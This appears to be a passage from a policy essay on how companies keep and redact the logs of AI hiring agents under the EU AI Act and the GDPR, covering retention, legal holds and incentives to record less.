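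| Part of the log | Kept for | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Name, contact details and text extracted from the CV | 6 months | Checking one person's score |
| Case number, age group, ratings, versions and reviews | 5 years | Comparing how the agent treated different groups |
| A hash of the CV file | 5 years | Confirming that the applicant's copy is the file the agent received |
| Rejection rates by age group, with no individual entries | As long as they are useful | Noticing slow changes |

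If applicant 417 sued after 14 months, the company could still say how the agent had rated that case and how it had rated older applicants in general. The applicant could supply their own copy of the CV, and a matching hash would confirm that it was the same file. The rejection email would need to include the case number, since the company would no longer have the applicant's name.

This division has two drawbacks. If the software misread the CV, a reviewer could find the error only with the extracted text or by running the same version of the software again. The entries kept for five years may also still count as personal data, because someone could often work out whom they describe, so the company would need to justify keeping them.

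Removing details from a record (redaction) can also destroy evidence. A log without ages can't show age discrimination. Using age groups instead of dates of birth is a reasonable compromise, but ethnicity is harder to handle because the GDPR gives it special protection and most employers don't collect it from applicants. When a case reaches court, the company can often remove the names of the other 2,399 applicants and keep everything needed for the comparison.

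A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may be relevant to a dispute. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, and to negotiate an end date for the hold. If one applicant complains, the hold should cover the whole batch, because discrimination can't be detected from a single score. A hold only helps if someone complains before the records are deleted. It would have saved the log if applicant 417 had written in May 2028, but not after July.

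### Whether companies will record less

A company that expects its log to become evidence may decide to record less. Article 12 of the AI Act prescribes no fields for hiring agents, so a cautious lawyer could advise leaving out anything the company doesn't need for compliance, such as the entry "Review before sending: none". The same lawyer would probably advise deleting everything after six months, so the minimum retention period would become the usual one.

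Companies have reacted this way to the risk of lawsuits before. For years, Google set many internal chats to delete themselves after 24 hours. In a 2023 trial brought by the games company Epic, the judge told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and Google lost. In a separate antitrust ruling in 2024, Judge Amit Mehta criticised Google for going to such lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail, but imposed no penalty for it. These cases are only indirect evidence about software logs, because they concern messages between people, who can choose what to write and where. Nobody can measure the effect on hiring agents until the duties begin in December 2027.

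The law also gives companies reasons to record more. A manufacturer covered by the Product Liability Directive may face a presumption of defectiveness if it fails to disclose evidence or omits logging that the law requires. An employer has a weaker incentive, because *Danfoss* requires statistics that the applicant may not have and *Meister* treats a refusal to disclose information as only one factor among several. A company that uses an AI agent for hiring may therefore benefit from recording little.

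Lawmakers could change this by limiting how courts use logs, much as airlines' non-punitive programmes encourage crews to accept the analysis of flight data. But such limits could harm applicants who claim discrimination, because they have to establish facts that suggest it and the log may be the only place to find them. Injured airline passengers depend less on flight data because they can claim compensation from the airline up to a set amount without proving fault.

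A better remedy would be to prescribe which fields hiring agents must log, as Article 12 does for remote biometric identification, and to require employers to keep the logs for as long as applicants can sue. No company would then gain an advantage in court by recording less than its competitors. The Commission could recommend these fields in its guidelines, but making them compulsory would probably require amending the Act.
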